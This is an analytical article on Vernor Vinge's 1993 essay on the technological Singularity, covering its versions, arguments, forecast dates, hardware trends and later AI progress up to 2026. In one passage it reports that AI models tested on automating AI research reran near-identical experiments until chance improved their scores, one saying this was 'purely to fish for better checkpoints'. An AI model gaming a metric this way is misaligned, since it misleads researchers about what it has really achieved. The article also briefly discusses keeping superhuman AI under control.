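# Vernor Vinge's 1993 Essay "The Coming Technological Singularity"

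## What the essay is and what it argues

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is a short essay by Vernor Vinge on the prospect of machines or enhanced humans more intelligent than any person alive. Vinge forecast that technology would create such minds within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called the creation of these minds, and the runaway change that would follow, the Singularity. He called the time after it, when humans no longer drive events, the Post-Human era.

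Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who specialised in distributed computing and computer architecture. He also wrote science fiction, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won the Hugo, the field's top prize, the same year the essay appeared.

### The symposium and the idea's earlier history

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. The symposium was meant to stimulate thinking across disciplines about the science and technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years, according to the catalogue entry for NASA's *Vision 21* (1993). Vinge was one of four keynote speakers the organisers chose, each of whom had contributed to two fields, according to the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). The others were Hans Moravec, a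 roboticist who had also proposed tethers for moving things in orbit; Carol Stoker, who worked on remotely operated robots and on Mars; and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality. Moravec mattered most to Vinge, who relied on his book *Mind Children* for the trend in computer hardware.

Vinge's thirty-year forecast was an odd answer to a question about the next thousand years. He admitted that he would be more comfortable if the events he predicted were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He also told his audience of space engineers that even interplanetary empires, once a safe middle ground for science fiction, now belonged to the time after the Singularity.

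Vinge had explored related ideas for most of his writing life. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986. In the essay he suggests that science-fiction writers felt the problem first, because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do, and their most careful extrapolations now led, sooner than before, to something they could not describe. This is good evidence of a difficulty in writing fiction but weak evidence about the future, since a writer would struggle to portray a mind far above his own whenever the story was set.

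### Three states of the text

The magazine version came about because Stewart Brand had been haunted by the technological singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* since he first read it. Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, was guest-editing an issue of its descendant, *Whole Earth Review*. According to his introduction to the magazine text, he asked Vinge for his current views, and Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, which he then revised and sent to Brand.

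The essay exists in three versions. The first is the NASA text of March 1993, and the second is the magazine text of that winter, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*. The third is Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, a chapter of the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* that prints the magazine text with comments Vinge added in 2003. The differences are larger than Vinge suggested when he called the magazine version "slightly changed".

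| Passage in the body of the essay | NASA text | Magazine text | With the 2003 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Meta-Golden Rule" on how to treat one's inferiors, which Vinge credits to I. J. Good | Present | Absent | Present |
| Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, as an example of rules built into a mind | Present | Absent | Present |
| The daydream of a "willing slave" with 1000 times its owner's abilities | Present | Absent | Absent |
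| The remark that the Internet may bring on the Singularity before anything else | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", where the great changes take hours | Present | Absent | Present |
| The fictional ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* | Present | Absent | Absent |

Vinge also removed small hedges from the winter magazine version, so he sounds more confident there than in the NASA text, which he presented in Ohio. In the NASA text he argues that humanity is on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life, while in the magazine he states this as fact. He also dropped two qualifiers from the NASA text, where he wrote that three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depend "in large part" on hardware and that he based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend.

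In his 2003 notes, Vinge stood by his earlier statement that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. But he added what he by then considered the strongest argument against the idea, that people might never learn to organise software well enough to use the hardware. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more.

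Vinge may have written the notes for a magazine issue that never reached print. The novelist Charles Stross (2002) told a mailing list that December that *Whole Earth* was giving its entire spring 2003 issue to the Singularity and had invited Vinge to contribute. The following July, the online science-fiction magazine *The Infinite Matrix* (2003) reported that lack of money had delayed the issue and that extracts were online. An annotated reprint of an essay from the same magazine would suit that invitation well. But Stross does not mention what Vinge was going to write, and the anthology credits only the 1993 symposium, so the connection is a plausible guess.

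### The argument in six steps

Without its asides, the essay runs like this:

1. Computer hardware has improved at a steady pace for decades, and on that basis Vinge expects greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. It could arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people working through very close interfaces with machines, or through biological improvement of the human intellect.
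2. If people can build a machine that equals a human mind, they or their machines can build a better one shortly afterwards.
3. Minds better than ours will make progress faster than we do. Part of that progress will be the creation of still more intelligent minds, in still less time.
4. Human models of the future stop working at that point, and the Post-Human era begins.
5. Nobody can prevent this if it is possible at all, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only lets someone else get there first. Nor can anybody keep a superhuman mind safely locked up or bound by rules.
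6. People can still influence the starting conditions. Vinge recommends work on Intelligence Amplification (IA), his term for reaching superhuman ability through networks, interfaces and human-computer teams instead of stand-alone AI. He admits that he cannot show it to be safer, and he thinks that even the kindest outcome would upset our idea of what a self is.

Vinge supports these steps unevenly. He bases his expectations for hardware on a measured trend. For the move from human-level to superhuman machines, he says only that there is "little doubt" about it. For the runaway, he writes that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include making better minds, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

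In about 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the Singularity from a group of writers and researchers, and Vinge replied to each. The philosopher Max More found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge answered that, in his experience, most people had more trouble believing in a human-level machine than in the further step to superintelligence. His reply describes what people find believable but doesn't rebut More's objection.

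### What "Singularity" means

Vinge's definition of the singularity combines a cause, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, with an effect, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He treats the two as one thing, but either could occur without the other. Economics or biology might still be able to describe how superhuman minds behave, and ordinary technology might become too complex to forecast even if no superhuman mind existed.

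Vinge ultimately defines the Singularity by its cause. He calls superhumanity its essence, and says that without superhumanity we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a chapter from Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand notes that nanotechnology enthusiasts instead expected the Singularity when tiny machines could first copy themselves. But in his replies to Hanson's group, Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring about the Singularity, because the design problems would become so complex that progress would level off.

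The word "singularity" has misled some readers. In mathematics it is often a place where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does at zero, and several readers thought Vinge was predicting infinite progress. He told Hanson's group that he wasn't, and that this reading was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. The absolute value of x is an example, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so the rule for one side fails on the other, yet nothing is infinite. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) added the sense from physics, of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

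"Less knowable" is much milder than "must be discarded". By the time of the replies, Vinge had already reduced his thesis to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Critics in Hanson's group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, not to the possibility of creating them.

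Vinge explains why the break should be so sharp by comparing how animals, humans and machines solve problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines would run those experiments much faster still, and Vinge concludes that the result would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

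The comparison explains why Vinge expected acceleration, but it does not fully support his conclusion. The move from selection to foresight introduced a new method, while the next step, as he describes it here, only makes foresight faster. Later in the essay, Vinge himself says that speed alone is the lesser kind of superhumanity, and that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. A gap as wide as the one between humans and animals would require minds of a different kind, and the analogy with simulation gives no reason to expect them.

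### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge knew he was not the first to describe a technological singularity. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge points out that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of normal progress, not the superhuman intellect that Vinge expects to cause the break.

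Vinge's account of what would cause the singularity came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. In the passage Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

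The early part of Good's argument holds up well. If humans can build a machine that is better at design than they are, the machine should be able to get further than they did. But Good moves too fast when he says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because a single improvement is not an explosion. If the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75, with each gain half the one before, the machines will improve forever without reaching 2.

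Vinge adds to Good's picture the claim that each new generation of minds will take less time to create than the last. This is compatible with very different futures, and the essay gives no basis for choosing between them. If the first redesign takes ten years and every later one takes half as long as the one before, all the redesigns, however many there are, will be finished within twenty years. If instead the second takes a half of ten years, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, each is still quicker than the one before, but ten redesigns take about 29 years and a hundred take about 52. This slower schedule is literally an "exponential runaway", as Vinge puts it, because the number of generations grows roughly tenfold every 23 years, and it fits his insistence that nothing becomes infinite. The faster schedule better fits his other phrase, "in the blink of an eye".

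Vinge thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but failed to pursue its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a little hard on Good, whose condition that the machine be docile, which Vinge quotes in full, shows that he had seen the problem of control. The analogy is also imperfect because rabbits did not design us. Vinge later half concedes this point, allowing that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with humanity's violent evolutionary past. But his objection that the machine would not be our tool still holds, since a benign creature need not serve us, just as people can be kind to rabbits without working for them.

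While preparing the 2003 notes, Vinge went back to Good's 1965 paper and found it "even more insightful" than his quotation had made it look. Good had speculated that a human-machine partnership might be an interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine, whereas Vinge had presented intelligence amplification (IA) as an alternative to AI that people might prefer. Good had even proposed human-computer chess teams, which Vinge had recommended in 1993 as an IA project without crediting anyone.

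## The forecast: four routes to superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vinge described four possible routes to a superhuman mind: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close human-computer interfaces, and biology. He was confident in his forecast partly because only one of them has to work.

How much confidence the four routes add depends on whether they can fail separately. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each route has a 30% chance of success by 2030. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. But Vinge says that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and his 2003 notes add that the fourth, biology, does too, indirectly. Suppose instead that hardware has a 60% chance of improving enough and that, if it does, each route has an independent 50% chance.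 Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 56%, and adding more routes that depend on hardware could not raise it above 60%.

The extra routes do help if nobody can work out how to program a mind. A person with a very good interface might still become superhuman, because the human brain supplies the part that nobody can program. So the list should raise confidence that software problems won't prevent superhuman intelligence, but it offers very little evidence about whether hardware will keep improving. In a later talk, which Brand summarised in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge still thought a Singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome, and he expected AIs to drive it.

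### What Vinge predicted, and by when

In the abstract, Vinge predicted only that "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by March 2023. He went further in the body of the essay, where he expected superhuman intelligence to be created in that time. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for the previous thirty years.

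The abstract's prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023 is hard to test. If "means" only requires enough computing power, somebody could have it for decades without knowing what to do with it. If Vinge meant that people would know how to build a mind more capable than a human's across the board, he missed the deadline. It is fairer to judge him by his statement that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves four more years. That statement isn't very precise either, since "surprised" could mean that he gave later dates a one-in-five chance or a one-in-fifty chance.

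### Rebuilding the dates

Vinge never derives 2005 or 2030. The closest he comes is his account of an August 1992 workshop, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants mostly agreed that a mind could run on something other than biology, but they disagreed about how far computers were from hardware parity, meaning the raw processing power of a human brain. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of parity. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

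A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings and a ten-billionfold gain about 33, so the date of parity depends on how long a doubling takes. Counting from 1992:

| Time per doubling | Gap of three orders closes | Gap of ten orders closes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moravec's figure at the symposium) | 2012 | 2058 |
| 18 months (a common rule of thumb) | 2007 | 2042 |
| 15 months (the fastest supercomputers since 1993) | 2004 | 2033 |

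The majority's estimate of ten to forty years gives a range of 2002 to 2032. Vinge probably based his window of 2005 to 2030 on that range, which is slightly wider at both ends.

If so, the late end of the range is hard to reconcile with his upper date of 2030. Vinge also argued that the software would be tricky to devise, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software might take longer still, an arrival after 2030 should not have surprised him. His upper date makes sense only if he expected hardware to match the brain fairly early in the range.

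In his paper in the NASA proceedings, Moravec started from the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He compared its detection of edges and motion with robot vision programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching it would take a billion computations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. The estimate extrapolates a long way from one piece of tissue, but it can at least be checked against real machines.

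The fastest computer on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, was a CM-5 at Los Alamos, built by the workshop's host, Thinking Machines. It ran at 59.7 billion operations a second on the Linpack benchmark, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Moravec's estimate for the human brain was about 170 times higher. At his pace of a thousandfold increase every twenty years, the fastest computers would close that gap around 2008. Moravec put average computers a million times short of humans in perception and movement, a gap that would close in 2033, after forty years at the same pace. Much of the spread in "ten to forty years" may therefore come from the difference between the best machines and ordinary ones.

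Supercomputers beat that schedule. Japan's Earth Simulator passed ten trillion operations a second on Linpack in 2002. By 2024 the fastest machine was El Capitan in the United States, at 1.742 billion billion operations a second, according to *Fastest supercomputer by year*. That is 29 million times the CM-5's speed and about 170,000 times Moravec's estimate for a brain. If Moravec was roughly right, brain-scale hardware has existed for more than twenty years, and for most of that time nobody used it to build anything like a general human intellect. Vinge was right that software would lag, but the lag lasted through most of the 2005 to 2030 period he forecast.

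AI clusters look even faster, though comparing them with the CM-5 can mislead. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, about what the largest AI cluster held in 2024, can in theory perform about 10^20 operations a second, or 1.7 billion times the CM-5's measured speed. But those are 16-bit operations, which are much less precise than Linpack's 64-bit arithmetic. At 64 bits the same chips can perform about a fifteenth as many. Theoretical peaks also overstate a machine's actual speed. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* gives the CM-5 a peak of 131 billion operations a second, more than twice what it achieved. Still, neural networks run well on low-precision arithmetic, so the 16-bit figure may be the better one to compare with a brain. On Linpack, El Capitan would still have to be about 340 times faster to close the ten-order gap of the workshop's pessimists, while by the 16-bit count the AI clusters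 of 2026 have probably closed it.

Moravec looked at the same hardware trend and gave later dates than Vinge did. He expected robots with a simulator of their surroundings in the 2020s, robots that could also reason in the 2030s, and machines able to replace people in every essential task from 2050. His forecast included physical skills, such as finding a knife on a kitchen counter. He thought these were far harder than reasoning, because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and rational thought over perhaps a hundred thousand. Vinge's forecast required only intelligence, so a machine could fulfill it without having these physical skills.

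### The forecast in December 2026

Vinge's essay doesn't define "greater than human intelligence", so whether his event has happened depends on how the phrase is read. On a narrow reading, such as skill at arithmetic, it had happened before he spoke, though nobody took this as the end of the human era. Moravec noted that average computers were already a million times better than people at arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong, whereas a computer in 1989 produced more than a billion digits.

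A more demanding reading is superhuman performance on hard intellectual problems whose answers can be checked. Machines now meet this standard in parts of mathematics and programming. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The best-known measure for programming is the time horizon, which the AI evaluator METR defines as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

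The 27-hour figure is less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

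The models look much less superhuman at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. So nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine by Good's standard, which covers *all* intellectual activities.

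The reading of "superhuman intelligence" closest to Vinge's argument is a mind that can drive progress, including progress in making better minds. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested part of this directly. They chose a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen it to come up with something as good. Each model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and Fable described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The test was harsh in one respect, because the target was an idea that had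 already worked, and most human ideas for new training methods don't. But newer models whose training data probably included the method still failed to match it fully, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

Progress is nonetheless speeding up with AI's help. METR studied research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, something like the acceleration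 Vinge described has begun before the superhuman mind he expected to cause it.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months for four more years, to the end of 2030, it will grow about 10,000 times, from 27 hours to some 140 years of full-time work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is far messier than benchmarks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he calculates that estimates based on the benchmark trend are 33 and 41 times too long for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. A constant error of that size would delay the forecast by only about five doublings, or a year and a half. His more serious objection is that the gap is growing, which would mean that real-world ability is improving more slowly than the benchmark trend. Neither the benchmark trend nor the real-world one measures the judgement that the models lack.

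Vinge's forecast has held up better than one would expect of a forecast made in 1993. He was wrong if he meant 2023, but he could still be right about 2030. For that to happen, machines would have to become good at choosing what to work on and judging whether the results are useful, in addition to solving the problems that people set them.

### Jobs and other symptoms

Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, truly productive work would belong to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true. Radical ideas would also become commonplace ever faster. He recalled that ideas took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that his imagination might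 just be failing with age.

Automation has moved on to higher-level work since 1993. Vinge's examples then were symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design, which spared people low-level drudgery, whereas current models write software and prove theorems. Unemployment has not risen to match. The US rate was about 7% when he spoke and between 4 and 5% throughout 2025. Workers' share of national income has fallen since 1993, which is closer to his remark about a shrinking productive elite, but economists have several explanations for that besides automation. Hong's result suggests one reason why automation has taken over tasks faster than whole jobs, which is that a model can do many parts of a job brilliantly and still not be good enough to be given the job.

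This is weak evidence against the forecast, because Vinge never said how long before the Singularity jobs would disappear. If models remain slightly worse than employees until shortly before they surpass them, mass unemployment would come late and give little warning.

### Was amplification the easier road?

Vinge thought it "very likely" that Intelligence Amplification (IA) would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so adding to a human ought to be easier than working out what humans are and then building machines with all the same qualities. He proposed a list of projects, two of which are specific enough to check.

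One proposal was to let human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everybody, and Vinge wondered what a person could do with that power. His 2003 notes pointed to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who had developed such matches as "advanced chess". Kasparov played the first against Veselin Topalov in 1998 and drew 3–3, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers, so the computers had removed much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at managing their machines. For a while, Vinge was right that a team could be better than either partner.

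It didn't last, because chess programs kept improving until the human had little left to add. Correspondence chess, which allows computer help, is now the nearest thing to Vinge's tournaments, and nearly all its top games end in draws. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so this doesn't prove that the humans add nothing. The pattern extends beyond chess. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

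The other project was a direct link into the brain. Vinge suggested that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. In a Stanford trial published in 2023, a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease produced 62 words a minute through an implant, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Choosing one of 125,000 words takes about 17 bits, so her rate was about 18 bits a second, before accounting for the roughly one word in four that was wrong. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second, but this was in sheep, using their brain activity to identify which sounds it had played to them.

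Vinge was right that a slow link between brain and computer would be valuable to patients, and even slower links than he expected have proved useful. But such links have made almost no progress as a route to superhuman intelligence. A healthy person still communicates faster by talking, since ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries about 42 bits a second.

Vinge wrongly assumed that engineers would have to figure out "what we really are" before they could build a mind. They mostly skipped that step and trained large neural networks on what people had written, much of it on the Internet, which Vinge had listed as an IA project. The brain proved difficult to build on because surgery is slow and neurons don't keep getting faster, as computer chips do.

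Teams of humans and computers are still ahead of AI working alone in one important field, AI research. Owen and Bye's models, working alone, could not match a single good human idea, while Anthropic's researchers, working with AI, may be making progress twice as fast as before. Vinge called this kind of collaboration intelligence amplification (IA), and it is how people currently build better AI. It may be temporary, as it was in chess.

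## Could it fail to happen, be forbidden or be confined?

Vinge considered three ways his forecast might not come true or not matter. The Singularity might be impossible, governments might forbid it, or people might build superhuman minds and keep them safely confined. He took the first seriously enough to describe the world that would result, and he rejected the other two.

### How it might fail to happen

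Vinge cited two arguments against machine intelligence but explained neither. One, by the physicist Roger Penrose, starts from Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician who understands the rules can see that the statement is true, so mathematicians must do something that no set of rules, and therefore no computer, can do. The usual reply is that the mathematician must first know that the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent.

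The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect but he understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Vinge wrote that "we might never see a Singularity" if Roger Penrose's or John Searle's argument against machine intelligence is right, or if single neurons compute far more than most people at a 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation workshop believed. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. They would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

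Searle's argument doesn't rule out the singularity. He denied that the man in the Chinese room understands Chinese, not that his answers are good. A machine could design better chips without understanding them, and runaway improvement would still happen. Penrose's argument is a stronger objection, since he thought there were things a computer could never do. But he also thought that the brain does them by physical means, and the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that engineers might then build the same physics into a machine. Ordinary computers have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is close to the work Penrose thought they couldn't do.

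Computer hardware kept getting faster after the date when Vinge said its performance would level off. Clock speeds stalled in about 2005 because chips were overheating, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip. The supercomputer El Capitan is nearly 50,000 times as fast as the best supercomputer of 2002.

Vinge compared this stalled world to one that Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist, had described in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent expected progress to end because the comfort it brings makes people lose the urge to master the world, and because the arts and sciences run short of new things to find. People in Vinge's stalled world would still want progress but could no longer manage the complexity. Stent had written that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast, and Vinge agreed. Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Stent,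 to comment in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, but Stent did not.

Vinge (2007) was much less optimistic about a world without the Singularity when he returned to the idea in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Buyers then stop wanting faster chips that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials stagnates for lack of better computers. Hardware stops improving even though no physical limit prevents further progress. He still allowed for a golden age afterwards, but he thought it much more plausible that civilisation would go through repeated disasters and recoveries.

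### The logarithmic law and the answer to it

The 2007 story grew out of the objection that Vinge had called the strongest in his 2003 notes, that people might have the hardware and never learn to organise it. He put it as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, is proportional to the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

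E = k log H

Every thousandfold gain in hardware then adds the same fixed amount to E. If the first thousandfold gain takes software from 10 to 20 on some scale, the second takes it to 30 and the third to 40, when the hardware is a billion times as powerful as at the start. The 29-millionfold gain from the CM-5 to El Capitan would equal about two and a half of these steps.

This is discouraging, but it would not end progress. As long as hardware keeps doubling at regular intervals, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and so does the effectiveness of software. The law also allows runaway growth. Suppose that software twice as effective lets engineers fit twice as many hardware doublings into a year. The yearly gain in effectiveness is then proportional to effectiveness itself, so effectiveness grows exponentially. Progress stops in Vinge's 2007 story only because failed projects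 also destroy the demand for better chips.

The law also has no definite meaning until somebody says how to measure effectiveness. Vinge admitted this when he first presented the law to Hanson's group in 1998. He called it "a bungle" as stated and said he wasn't claiming it was true. Whether the law seems to hold depends on the measure chosen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a standard measure of a language model's prediction error fell by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in computing, which looks much like Murphy's Counterpoint. But METR's time horizon, at its current pace, grows about tenfold a year, which looks like the opposite.

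Vinge had given a better answer to this objection in 1993, five years before he wrote the objection down. The NASA proceedings transcribe the symposium's panel discussion, in which the moderator asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that the word "design" might have to be weakened. He said that builders of the largest systems were already using tools to generate possible solutions, then choosing among them with other tools and their own gut feeling. They would not understand the final creature, he said, just as parents don't understand their children.

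Moravec described the same change in robotics. In the 1970s programmers wrote vision programs by hand and adjusted a few parameters at the end. By 1993 they had about a hundred times the computing power, and the programs that worked best had several thousand parameters, which another program adjusted until performance stopped improving. Modern machine learning uses the same method, sometimes with a trillion parameters or more.

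In 1998 Vinge proposed a test based on how people built software. If they kept using deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years animal or biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. In a 2005 talk to programmers, he listed "training/teaching" among the forms that programming might take and suggested that hardware might at last be good enough for neural nets (Vinge, 2005). In 2012 a neural network won the main image recognition competition by a wide margin, and the field adopted such networks. By Vinge's test, the evidence now favours the Singularity over Murphy's Counterpoint.

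Search needs a way to judge its results, though. Moravec mentioned in passing that it can find a clever algorithm "if you have a criterion for what you want". People no longer have to understand the solution, but they or their tools must still be able to recognise a good one. This is easy for a proof but hard for a research plan, and current models are likewise strong at proofs and weak at research plans. If the software problem remains, it is probably in tasks whose results are hard to judge.

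### Could governments forbid it?

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so compelling that somebody will pursue it whatever the danger.
3. A law or custom restrains only the people who keep to it.
4. So a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

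Vinge thought progress toward the Singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Many people find his reasoning natural. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, they agreed that the government would probably not try to prevent superhuman AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

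But fear of losing control changes the argument more than Vinge allowed. In a made-up example with two rival governments, one that builds the machine alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but if control of the machine is lost, each loses 100 instead. A second builder cancels the first one's lead without adding to the danger. If the chance of losing control is 5%, building alone is worth 4.5 on average, and each government does better by building, whether or not the other does. This leads to the trap Vinge had in mind, in which both build and end up at −5, although they would have had 0 under a ban.

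If the chance is 20% instead, building alone is worth −12, so each government would rather hold back as long as the other does too. It builds only if it expects its rival to build, because being left behind (−28) would be worse than building too (−20). A ban can then survive if each side can check on the other. With these numbers, a government no longer gains by building alone once the risk passes about 9%. Vinge's argument therefore works best for governments that are not very frightened, although he applied it to governments in deadly fear.

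Vinge's view that a superhuman mind would not be anybody's tool makes the difficulty worse, because the winner of the race would then get no lasting advantage from it. His best defence is that nobody will know which step is the last. He imagined surprised researchers saying, "We were just tweaking some parameters". Every earlier step brings real advantages, so a government that wanted to be safe would have to give them up well before it could see the danger.

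Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected historical cases of technological restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Hardly anybody pursues human cloning or the genetic enhancement of children, even though a country that did might become more competitive and no worldwide treaty forbids it. These cases show that people don't always develop valuable technologies as soon as they can. They are weaker evidence about an arms race, because none of these technologies offers a quick advantage over a rival. For example, an army would have to wait twenty years for genetically enhanced children to grow up.

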